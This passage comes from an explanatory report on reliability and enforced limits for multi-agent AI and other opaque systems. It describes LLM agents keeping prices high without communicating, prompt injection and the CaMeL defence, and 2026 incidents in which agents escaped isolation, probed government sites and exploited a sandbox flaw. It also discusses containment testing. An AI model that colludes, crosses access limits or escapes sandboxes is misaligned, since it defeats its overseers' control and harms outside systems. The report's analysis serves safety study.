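where β is the chance that an agent picks up the mistake from another agent it hears from, δ is the chance that an agent drops it, and ρ(A) measures how connected the team is. In a team of nine, ρ(A) is about 2.8 if eight agents communicate only with a central one, and 8 if everyone communicates with everyone. If β is 5 per cent and δ is 20 per cent, the mistake dies out in the first team (0.05 × 2.8 = 0.14) and spreads in the second (0.05 × 8 = 0.40).

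In the experiments, however, mistakes spread faster through teams with a central agent than through decentralised ones, so having fewer connections isn't enough to protect a team. Agents may be more likely to believe a central agent than a peer, which would make β higher.

This seems to conflict with the low error amplification in the centralised teams that Kim and colleagues studied, but a central agent can either catch a mistake before it reaches other agents or pass it on to all of them. A designer who adds a central agent should therefore test how it handles a planted mistake, as well as how well it assigns work.

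### Separate agents that keep prices high

Agents can also affect each other without being on a team or exchanging messages. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, created a market with two firms, each using its own AI agent to set its price. The agents' instructions were to maximize long-run profit, and did not mention cooperation or the other firm's use of AI. After each round, the agents saw both prices.

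The researchers wrote the rule for how customers behave, so they could calculate what competition should produce. When each unit costs 1 to make, firm 1 sells

q₁ = 100w₁ / (w₁ + w₂ + 1), where w₁ = exp(4(2 − p₁)).

Here p₁ is firm 1's price, exp(x) means e to the power x, and w₂ is the same expression with firm 2's price. A firm's profit is its price minus 1, multiplied by the number of units it sells.

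| Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| 1.60 | 1.92 | 41 | 17 |

The firms earn the most in total when both charge 1.92, the price a monopolist would choose. But each could then earn more in the next round by charging less than the other. If both think only about the next round, prices fall to 1.47, where neither gains by changing its price.

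The AI agents kept their prices above that level. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. The average price over the last 50 of 300 rounds was 1.79, about 70 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The original experiments with GPT-4 had also produced high prices.

Avoiding a price war seems to be part of the reason. Each agent kept notes from one round to the next, and some included warnings about price cuts that the other firm might match. To test whether the notes affected prices, the researchers went back to earlier points in the GPT-4 experiment and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about either avoiding a price war or undercutting the competitor. The first raised the agent's next price by about 0.04 on average, and the second lowered it by about the same amount.

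Testing one agent alone would have been misleading. With no competitor, GPT-4 soon found the most profitable price, as a seller would want. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it said no. The problem became visible only when two agents competed and someone compared their prices with the competitive level. A regulator watching a real market would not know that level as precisely.

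Changing the instructions helped only a little. GPT-4 charged less when it was told that a lower price usually sells more, but the average was still 1.69. The researchers then told it to prefer early profits to later ones. Economists would expect this to lower prices, because a future price war should matter less to a seller with that preference. The average stayed at 1.69, and the agents wrote about price wars more often in their notes.

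None of this required the joint planning that Drexler and Yudkowsky disagreed about. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several products to sell also colluded, by dividing the market between them. These simulated markets are much simpler than real ones, but Fish and colleagues found similar results when demand varied randomly and when one firm had a better product.

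### A million steps without a mistake

Dividing work can also make it far more reliable. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Leading models at the time usually failed with more than about six disks.

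The researchers gave each move to a separate agent running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. Their method had three parts:

1. Each agent saw only the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It gave the next move and the resulting position.
2. Several agents answered the same question, until one answer was three votes ahead of any other.
3. The system threw away answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these often came from an agent that had become confused.

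The system solved the puzzle without a single mistake. If each vote is right with probability p, an answer has to lead by k votes, and the task has s steps, the chance of getting every step right is at least

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ,

as long as the mistakes are independent and p is above one half. For example, agents that are wrong once in 1,000 times would make about 1,000 mistakes over the whole puzzle without voting. With a lead of three votes, they would have a 99.9 per cent chance of making none.

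Here, testing the components did predict how the whole system would behave. Meyerson and colleagues measured models' error rates on a sample of moves, then used the results to choose a model, decide how large a lead to require and estimate the cost. This worked because the whole solution is correct if every move is correct, and because the position of the disks contains everything the next agent needs to know.

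The mistakes also have to be mostly independent. If most agents preferred the same wrong answer, more votes would make that answer more likely to win. In two runs on the same 10,000 sample moves, the agents never got the same move wrong in both runs. But some moves in the full puzzle were harder, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

The researchers supplied the strategy, and the agents only carried it out. An ordinary computer program could also have solved the puzzle. The method should suit long jobs made of small steps with definite answers, such as copying figures from a million invoices. It would be much harder to apply to the sepsis program, because no step with a correct answer can settle how much money to spend on catching one more patient.

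## Tests and failures of enforced limits on software and AI agents

The agents in the shared-order experiment did better when software stopped them from ordering before they had read their messages. Engineers have enforced limits on ordinary programs for decades, so some of the best evidence about whether limits hold comes from computer security. AI agents are a harder test because they can search for ways around a limit.

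### Limiting a program that nobody understands

Suppose an agent that books lorries for the tyre factory tries to open the payroll file. The operating system checks the list of files the agent may open, doesn't find this one and refuses. The result is the same whether the agent is confused, under an attacker's control or trying to steal, so nobody needs to know why it tried to open the file.

Engineers combine four methods:

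- *Isolation* gives a program its own memory, files and network, with no way to reach anyone else's.
- *Least privilege* decides what goes inside. The lorry agent gets the delivery calendar but not the payroll.
- *Permissions attached to data* stay with a piece of information as it moves. If the payroll file has the label "personnel only", so does any summary that a program makes from it.
- *A small trusted part* handles every request that crosses a limit. Programs must have no way to avoid it, and it should be small enough for people to check thoroughly.

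These methods control what a program can access but not how well it uses that access, so the lorry agent could still book 400 lorries for a Sunday.

Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, point out that most techniques for building secure computers date from the 1960s and 1970s. They attribute the slow adoption to cost, because a multi-trillion-dollar industry already depends on insecure foundations. They suggest adding secure parts inside existing systems, much as owners strengthen old buildings against earthquakes during other renovations. They also argue that the world can't be safe from advanced AI until it is safe from cyberattack, because once an AI system escapes confinement, only the security of the computers it reaches can limit it.

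### Attacking a helicopter from the inside

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested these methods in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which ended in 2017. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, describes the work on two aircraft: a hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

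Professional attackers first tried the original software. They took over the quadcopter easily and broke into the helicopter's software within an hour. The engineers then rebuilt much of the software in four steps:

1. They wrote a precise model of the components and the connections between them, and used assume-guarantee reasoning to check that the design met its requirements.
2. They rewrote critical components in a programming language that rules out many common memory errors.
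3. They ran the components on seL4, a small *kernel* (the core of an operating system). A computer-checked proof shows that seL4 allows only the communication that the design declares.
4. They used a tool to generate the final system, including its settings, directly from the model.

According to DARPA (2025), the team rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. It left some software alone, including the camera program, which ran on ordinary Linux inside a sealed compartment. The engineers didn't have to trust that program or know what it would do, so this is a fair test of a boundary around an opaque system.

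The attackers had the design documents, the source code and the results of the engineers' analysis. At first they attacked from outside, by radio. Later, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, the engineers let them start from inside the Linux compartment. In flight tests of the helicopter, rogue camera software tried to change the route, and a virus from a maintenance device tried to spread to the rest of the mission computer. Both attacks failed against the final version. The attackers found no exploitable flaw in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft.

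Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) reports that the attack on the helicopter compromised some subsystems but could not affect safe flight. With compartments, the camera can fail without bringing down the helicopter. DARPA was confident enough to run the final attack with two test pilots on board, and they couldn't tell the new software from the old by how the helicopter flew.

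DARPA also took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hackers' conference, in August 2021. Gernot Heiser (2021), whose team worked on the kernel, reported that the hackers failed completely. This is weaker evidence than the earlier tests because he doesn't say how many people tried or for how long.

The engineers knew the guarantees had gaps. Anyone could still jam the radio. The helicopter's flight-control computer ran an unverified commercial operating system and relied on the mission computer to keep attackers away from it. Most of the tool that generated the final system was also unverified.

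The most important gap for AI is that the kernel does not block harmful commands from an authorised user. The engineers assumed that an authorised operator may give any command, including one that crashes the aircraft, so an attacker who stole the operator's identity could do the same. An AI agent is often in the operator's position. If a company lets an agent delete files, even a perfect kernel will not stop it from deleting the wrong ones.

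Rewriting 80 per cent of a program is also impractical for a neural network, so it matters whether the method works on unmodified software. Collins Aerospace (2025) put unmodified software for a team of surveillance drones inside a compartment on seL4. The software still completed a simulated mission on real hardware, but the trial did not test the system against attackers.

### Separating an agent's plan from what it reads

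Unlike the helicopter, a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as the same kind of text, so a sentence in an email can work as an order. Planting such a sentence is called *prompt injection*. Developers can train models to ignore planted orders, but *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that this training offers no formal guarantee and that attackers can adapt to it.

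CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues designed in 2025, uses two models and an ordinary program instead. Suppose a manager at the tyre factory asks an agent to pay the latest invoice from a rubber supplier:

1. A *privileged* model sees the manager's request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, gets the amount and account number from it, and makes the payment.
2. A *quarantined* model reads the email and picks out the amount and the account number. It has no access to any tools.
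3. An interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks a set of rules. For example, one rule might allow payments only to accounts on the factory's list of suppliers.

The email may contain an instruction to send the customer list to a stranger. The instruction might mislead the quarantined model, but that model can't send anything, and the plan has no step for sending the list. If the email gives a stranger's account number, the interpreter blocks the payment.

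CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a set of tests in which agents do office work and some of the material they read contains planted instructions. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that an agent using CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, a loss of about one in 12 of the tasks the undefended agent could do. That loss seems well worth accepting for a company whose agents read email from strangers.

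Some of the loss is hard to avoid. If the manager writes "do whatever the supplier asks in this email", the right plan depends on text withheld from the privileged model. CaMeL also can't verify that permitted data is true. A supplier's email could give the amount due as £9,000 instead of £900, and the payment would go through unless another rule capped it.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to groups of agents, in which planted text can pass from one agent to the next. In one example, the planted text reaches both an agent that searches a database and the agent that assigns the work. It arrives through their tools, so CaMeL treats it as data and it can't change either agent's plan. According to the paper, CaMeL should cause fewer tasks to fail as models get better at planning and writing code.

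### Agents that crossed their limits

HACMS and CaMeL faced attackers whom researchers had invited or simulated. In 2026, AI agents crossed real limits without anyone telling them to.

In July, OpenAI's models got past the controls isolating them during a test of their hacking ability. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full ability, and that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

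The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but the isolation failed because they could all use one internal service, which gave them a route to both.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the changes that followed. The company removed vulnerable shared services, cut back permanent permissions and redesigned its networks so that a single break-in would not be enough to reach the internet. It also expanded its monitoring, with detectors that now check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators. This adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the monitored work.

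Another limit failed on 20 September. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an agent in training got through a gap in the network filtering and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring worked fairly well, raising an alert about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member responded three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the training run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

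In August OpenAI had said that if its teams saw a likely violation of a critical security boundary and couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, they should pause the activity. If that rule covered this alert, the response took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October and decided never to resume that particular run. It was the company's second pause in three months, and the company expects to need more (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

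Condon also describes agents that went beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Some found and used developer keys to get data from the Department of Education, and others reposted information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. All the information was public. A sandbox that allows internet access would not have prevented this, because the agents used access they already had in unwanted ways.

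The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that Anthropic also reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude models had reached real systems outside the test environment. An external testing partner had set up the isolation incorrectly. Two affected companies didn't notice until Anthropic told them. Anthropic then moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability work.

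Three cases in 141,000 runs is a low rate, but it includes only the cases that the review found. It is also weak evidence of how strong the isolation would have been with the right settings, because in these cases the partner had not put the intended limit in place.

### Stopping a job in 35 seconds

OpenAI described its new arrangements in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, and the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 covers them in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Frontier models now train inside three layers of isolation. A sandbox restricts what the model may use, a virtual machine separates its work from the computer underneath, and an outer barrier cuts the group of computers off from the internet. OpenAI also blocked September's route at two independent layers.

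OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job. The delay exists because the computers briefly store each job's permission to run before checking it again, and OpenAI is working to remove this delay. The system cuts off output at the point where the model produces it, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build an off switch into a program. Output also stops if Control Room itself breaks down.

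The 35 seconds start only when someone decides to stop the job. In September, most of the delay came between the alert and the stop, so Control Room should help a lot with that kind of failure. It wouldn't have shortened the 12 minutes before the alert. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem together produced about 410,000 tokens a second. A group that size could produce 14 million tokens in 35 seconds and nearly 300 million in 12 minutes.

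Stopping a system also can't undo what has already happened, or stop a copy of the model on someone else's computers. Stan reports that experts have similar doubts about the "kill switches" some American politicians want to require, because companies spread large models over many data centres and may not control all of them.

The strictest limits apply only during research, when OpenAI accepts that alignment alone can't yet be relied on to prevent harm. Before releasing a model, OpenAI lets its staff use it for real work, where it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. The company then relies less on isolation and more on monitoring and the model's alignment. It tests alignment before relaxing the isolation, but a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass a poor one.

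OpenAI now also wants developers to write a structured safety argument before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* concedes that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

### Stronger models against stronger limits

An unchanged limit can become weaker if the system inside it gets better at finding flaws. OpenAI describes a model whose sandbox blocked it from uploading its work to a public website. The model spent an hour looking for a flaw, found one and uploaded the work. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each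 step.

Defenders can use the same ability first. The table assumes a sandbox with 20 flaws, any one of which is enough to escape. It also assumes that attempts are independent, that the contained model makes one attempt, and that defenders fix every flaw they find without adding new ones.

| Chance that the contained model finds each flaw | Tests beforehand | Chance that it finds a way out |
|---|---|---|
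| 1% | None | 18% |
| 10% | None | 88% |
| 10% | 50, by an equally good model | 1% |
| 10% | 50, by a model that finds each flaw 1% of the time | 71% |

Testing enforced limits works very well when the tester is as good as the model they confine, and poorly when the tester is much worse. A company training its most capable model yet may have only much worse testers, since it has to use earlier models. It can get better results by testing more often or by using partly trained versions of the new model as testers.

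OpenAI now has its strongest models attack its containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. It is much better for testers to find such flaws than for a model in training to. But these flaws were in defences OpenAI had already strengthened, and nobody can tell from the number found how many are left.

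The people who attacked the HACMS aircraft had no help from a model like Astra, so their failure is weak evidence of how such a model would do. A proof like the one for seL4 doesn't have this problem, because it applies equally to both kinds of attacker as long as its assumptions hold. A cleverer attacker would have to look for weaknesses that the proof doesn't cover, for example in the chip, the unverified software or the permissions that people had granted.

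AI could make such proofs much cheaper. Models have already written millions of lines of Lean, and ten agents were enough to produce a verified version of zlib. This could lower the cost of rebuilding existing software, which Peterson and colleagues identify as the main obstacle.

Verification would help only with failures represented in the model of the system. The 2026 incidents involved a shared service, a gap in a filter, an automatic stop that didn't work and a partner's wrong settings. HACMS shows how to prevent wrong settings, because its engineers generated them from a design they had checked instead of entering them by hand. But a helicopter's software stays much the same from one flight to the next, whereas researchers constantly change what runs in an AI company's data centre. They would have to update the proofs just as often, and AI would probably have to do most of that work.

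OpenAI's published layers of protection are alignment, isolation, blocking and monitoring, and do not include proofs. For now the company depends mainly on finding flaws before its models do. It expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. It calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may help defenders more than attackers.

Some limits may hold better than others. A bank's spending cap is a precise rule enforced by a small amount of code, so engineers could plausibly prove that it works and keep it working against a much stronger model. A sandbox for an agent that needs a web browser, a code editor and a hundred software packages has far more places for a flaw, and people will keep adding to it.

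## Opaque systems in use: where limits worked and where combinations failed

Organisations have run opaque systems inside limits for years, in offices, on roads and in financial markets. Records of their use are harder to interpret than experiments because nobody held the other conditions fixed, but they include situations that no tester thought of.

### Models inside a Danish government agency

The Danish Business Authority keeps a register of about 809,000 companies and receives about 292,000 annual statements a year. In 2017 it set up a laboratory to build machine-learning models for tasks such as finding mistakes and signs of fraud. In *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence*, Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2021) examined eight of its projects to find out how an agency that must justify its decisions could use models that nobody can explain.

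They held 21 interviews between August 2018 and October 2020, speaking with everyone in the laboratory at least once. One researcher, a doctoral student, also spent about every other working day at the agency and kept diaries. The team checked what people said against project documents and the agency's code. They had not planned to study envelopes, but found that Robbins's account of them fit what the staff were already doing.

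One model checks whether a document has a signature. When an outside evaluator gave it a picture of a wooden toy animal, the model judged the picture to be a signed document. The laboratory had trained it only on black-and-white documents, so it added a filter that removes other kinds of image before they reach the model. This was one of several limits:

| Limit | Who looked after it |
|---|---|
| A filter keeps out unsuitable images | The laboratory |
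| Models don't learn while in use | The laboratory and case workers, who discuss when to retrain them |
| A model flags a case only above a set level of confidence | Case workers, who can change the level for some models or mute a model altogether |
| A person verifies every decision that affects a company | Case workers |

A steering committee decided which models to put into use, and outside consultants maintained the software.

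The last limit also helps with explanations. If a company asks why the agency rejected its document, the case worker can reply that she looked at it and found no signature. How the neural network reached its result doesn't matter, because she has her own reason for the rejection. This partly meets Marwala's demand that someone give reasons and take responsibility. This approach works less well for the bankruptcy project, another of the eight, because nobody can look at a company's accounts and see whether it will fail next year.

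The limits also needed continual work. A case worker recalled a time when many bakeries were committing fraud. A model that had learned to flag bakeries would soon have been useless, because the same people moved on to selling flowers or making computers. Since the agency's models could not learn by themselves, staff had to notice these changes and retrain them.

The study shows that an ordinary organisation can use opaque models this way, and roughly how much human effort it takes. It can't show how much safer the limits made the agency, because Asatiani and colleagues report no error rates from before and after and had no similar agency for comparison. They acknowledge that they couldn't examine long-term effects. The agency paid half the doctoral student's funding, which may have made the account more favourable. Even so, the researchers advise organisations to look hard for a model people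 can understand before putting an opaque one in an envelope.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs a much larger and more dangerous opaque system. Its taxis rely heavily on neural networks and carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles this way. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers:

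| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The first row is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. Three crashes are few, but enough for a clear result. By a standard statistical method, they are consistent with a long-run average of up to about nine, which would still be 85 per cent fewer than for humans. The record provides much weaker evidence about deaths alone, because American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles and so would have been expected to be involved in only about three over this distance.

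The human figures come from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same cities. Waymo adjusted them to account for its taxis spending more time in some districts than others. It also raised the human figure for all injury crashes, since people don't report about a third of them. The human figures exclude freeways, so the comparison can't show whether the taxis are safer there.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) provides an outside check on Waymo's analysis of its own taxis. American insurers fund the institute, whose researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's taxis had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human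 drivers*. The institute also found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, very close to Waymo's own figure.

The advantage varied between cities. Waymo had 76 per cent fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 per cent more in Austin, where it had driven too little for a firm result. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish how far their driverless cars travel. The results therefore cover only Waymo, which chose to disclose its mileage, and driverless cars in general may have a worse record.

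### What the approved limits missed

Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026) sets out the conditions that California's Department of Motor Vehicles had approved for its taxis. They could use every type of road within a mapped area, at any speed limit and any hour, in rain and fog but not in widespread snow or ice. These limits are much looser than an airport shuttle's. The taxis still encounter cyclists, pedestrians and bad drivers, so their low crash rate must be due mostly to how well the system drives.

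A map also can't list every temporary danger inside a permitted area. Earlier in 2026, Waymo recalled its taxis after several drove past signs closing a ramp and into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The recall covered nearly 4,000 vehicles (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

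The recall did not solve the problem. Three taxis later entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and on another freeway a taxi tried to pass police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November the department banned Waymo from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) describes both incidents in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other cities too. The California halt was its second in the state that year, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

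The ban shows how a regulator can govern a system without understanding it. Officials removed freeways from the approved conditions without having to find out why the network misread a closed lane. Waymo has to show that its taxis can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they return to freeways. But the regulator acted only after repeated failures. It could not have learned of the problem from crash statistics, because the Highway 101 incident involved no collision or injuries.

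Each taxi is a separate machine, but a fault in the shared software affects the whole fleet. Waymo's two recalls in November concerned closed freeway lanes and traffic directed by hand (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*), and they covered all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One of 4,488 human drivers may misunderstand a police officer's signal, but they are unlikely to all misunderstand it in the same way.

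The taxis also share a team of people who respond remotely to their requests for help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many taxis stopped at junchions where the traffic lights had failed. Waymo explained that its cars can treat a dead light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. So many requests arrived at once that the replies were late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Testing one car at one dead light would not have revealed this problem, because the person would have replied promptly.

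Stopping isn't always safe either. If a Waymo taxi meets conditions outside its limits, it is supposed to reach a *minimal risk condition*, for example by pulling over. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a taxi from another company, Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but it made this one much worse. Cruise lost its permits to carry the public and to test without a driver, according to a California State Assembly paper.

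California has since allowed officials to send companies an electronic boundary around an emergency, as ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) describes. This limit doesn't depend on a car's ability to recognise a sign. Cars inside the boundary have to leave and others may not enter. Sierra Daily News reports that a company whose cars break the rule could have its permit restricted or suspended. The boundary should help at a large fire, but it will help less when a road crew puts out cones and nobody tells the company.

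### A crash made by programs that worked

Many trading firms use automatic programs that they keep secret, and some may not fully understand how their own programs will behave in an unusual market. In the *flash crash* of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down about 9 per cent on the day.

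Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint account that September. It describes roughly this sequence:

1. At 2:32 p.m. an investment company began to sell 75,000 *futures contracts*, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value follows the prices of 500 large companies. Its program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
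2. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and soon tried to sell them, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their total holdings by only about 200.
3. All this trading raised the volume, so the first program kept selling quickly into a falling market.
4. Other automatic traders paused or withdrew because prices were moving so strangely. Some shares had almost no buyers left, and a few sold for a cent.
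5. At 2:45:28 p.m. the futures exchange's software stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then began to rise.

If 50,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells about 4,500 in the next. If high-speed firms then trade contracts among themselves until the volume reaches 150,000 a minute, the program sells 13,500, although no new buyers have appeared. The designer had used volume as a sign of how many buyers there were, but it stopped being one during the crash. The same company had earlier sold a similar amount over more than five hours, using methods that took account of price and time.

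People still disagree about how much that sale mattered. In 2015 US authorities also accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, a practice known as *spoofing*. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016, but it is unclear how much he contributed to the crash.

The economist Andrei Kirilenko and his colleagues later compared the day with the three days before it and found that the high-speed firms traded much as usual during the crash. A regulator who had examined their programs on 5 May would therefore have seen nothing unusual.

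### Whether the later limits work

American regulators responded with limits that apply to any program, however it chooses its trades:

| Limit | How it works |
|---|---|
| Order checks, from 2011 | A broker's software must reject orders that are too large, wrongly priced or beyond a set amount of credit |
| Price bands for each share, from 2013 | For most large companies, trades must stay within about 5% of the recent average price. If the price stays stuck at the edge for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes |
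| Halts for the whole market, revised in 2013 | Trading stops for 15 minutes after a fall of 7%, and again at 13%. At 20% the market closes for the day |

The first limit is useful only if someone connects it to the system it is meant to restrict. In late July 2012 Knight Capital, a large American broker, began installing new software on its eight servers but missed one. When the market opened on 1 August, incoming orders switched on an old program that was still on that server. Knight made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million. The SEC found that the account in which the unwanted shares built up had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Keeping to the limit therefore depended on the staff.

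The price bands had a severe test on 24 August 2015, when shares fell sharply at the opening. The bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. They prevented shares from selling for a cent, as some had in 2010. But pauses in one market also made prices in another harder to judge. Many of the funds owned baskets of shares, and traders couldn't work out what a basket was worth while some of its shares weren't trading. Some funds fell much further than the shares they held.

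The market-wide halts stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and each time trading resumed without a collapse like the one in 2010. This is encouraging, though nobody knows what would have happened without the halts. The falls also had an obvious cause in the news, so the halts may have had less to correct.

China's experience suggests that a badly chosen trading halt can do harm. In January 2016 its stock exchanges introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5 per cent fall and closure for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The market closed early on the first day and again three days later, after about 15 minutes of trading. Regulators withdrew the system that night. Because the two thresholds were so close together, investors had good reason to sell before the market reached the second one and closed.

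The best evidence may still be the five-second trading pause in 2010, because prices began to recover so soon afterwards. The pause gave people and programs time to notice that the contracts had become cheap. A pause can do this without anyone diagnosing the problem, but only if there are willing buyers who need time to respond. Stopping trade in a worthless company's shares won't bring buyers back.

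### Petrol prices that rose together

Halts can stop a sudden fall, but some combinations do harm slowly. The economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. German stations must report every price change to a public database, so the researchers could follow nearly every station.

They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as a station changing its prices more often and responding faster to its rivals. Because stations with rising profits might have been more likely to buy it, they used the adoption decisions of whole brands instead of individual stations.

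In the 2020 version of the study, a station's margin, the gap between its price and its costs, rose by about 9 per cent on average after it adopted the software. Stations without a local competitor had no increase. Where two stations competed, margins did not rise when only one adopted it, but rose by about 28 per cent when both did.

Better knowledge of customers doesn't easily explain this pattern, because a station with no rival should have benefited from that too. The increase also took about a year to appear, which suggests that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other. This is consistent with the experiments by Fish and colleagues, in which two AI agents kept prices high without exchanging messages. But the researchers had to guess which stations were using the software, and they couldn't see how it worked. Competing stations may also have bought the software from the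 same supplier.

It is not clear that any limit on either station would have prevented this. If a station earns 8 cents on a litre, a 28 per cent increase in that margin adds about 2 cents, which is far too little to trigger a price cap or for a driver to notice. Economists needed several years of data from a whole country to find it.

### The Mars Polar Lander

On 3 December 1999 NASA lost contact with the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that was about to land near the planet's south pole. Nobody has found the wreck, and it sent no data during the descent. A review board concluded the next year that the most likely cause was a misunderstanding between the legs and the software:

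1. The lander unfolded its three legs about 1,500 metres above the ground. The jolt could make a sensor in a leg briefly send the signal that meant "touchdown".
2. The software was already reading the sensors, because the engineers wanted to keep the computer's workload steady. It stored the false signal.
3. At 40 metres the software began to act on touchdown signals. It found the stored one and switched off the engines.

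The lander would have been falling at about 13 metres per second at that point. Gravity on Mars adds 3.7 metres per second to a falling object's speed every second, so after the remaining 40 metres the lander would have hit the ground at √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second, or nearly 50 miles per hour.

This could happen without any part breaking. The sensors responded to a leg's jolt as such sensors normally do, the engines stopped on command, and the software met its written requirements. Some engineers knew that the sensors could give false signals, but the requirements the programmers worked from didn't mention them.

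Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, uses the case to argue that safety and reliability are different properties. A reliable component does what its specification requires, but the specification may be wrong for the system around it. She treats safety as enforcing constraints on the whole system. Here the constraint was that the engines must not stop above the ground. An engineer using her approach would start from that constraint and ask what could make the software violate it, instead of asking how often each sensor fails.

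The sociologist Charles Perrow attributes such accidents to two features of a system. The first is *complex interactions*, where parts affect each other in ways that people did not plan and cannot easily see. The second is *tight coupling*, where one event follows another so quickly and rigidly that nobody has time to step in.

| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Simple interactions | Assembly line | Dam |
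| Complex interactions | University | Nuclear power station |

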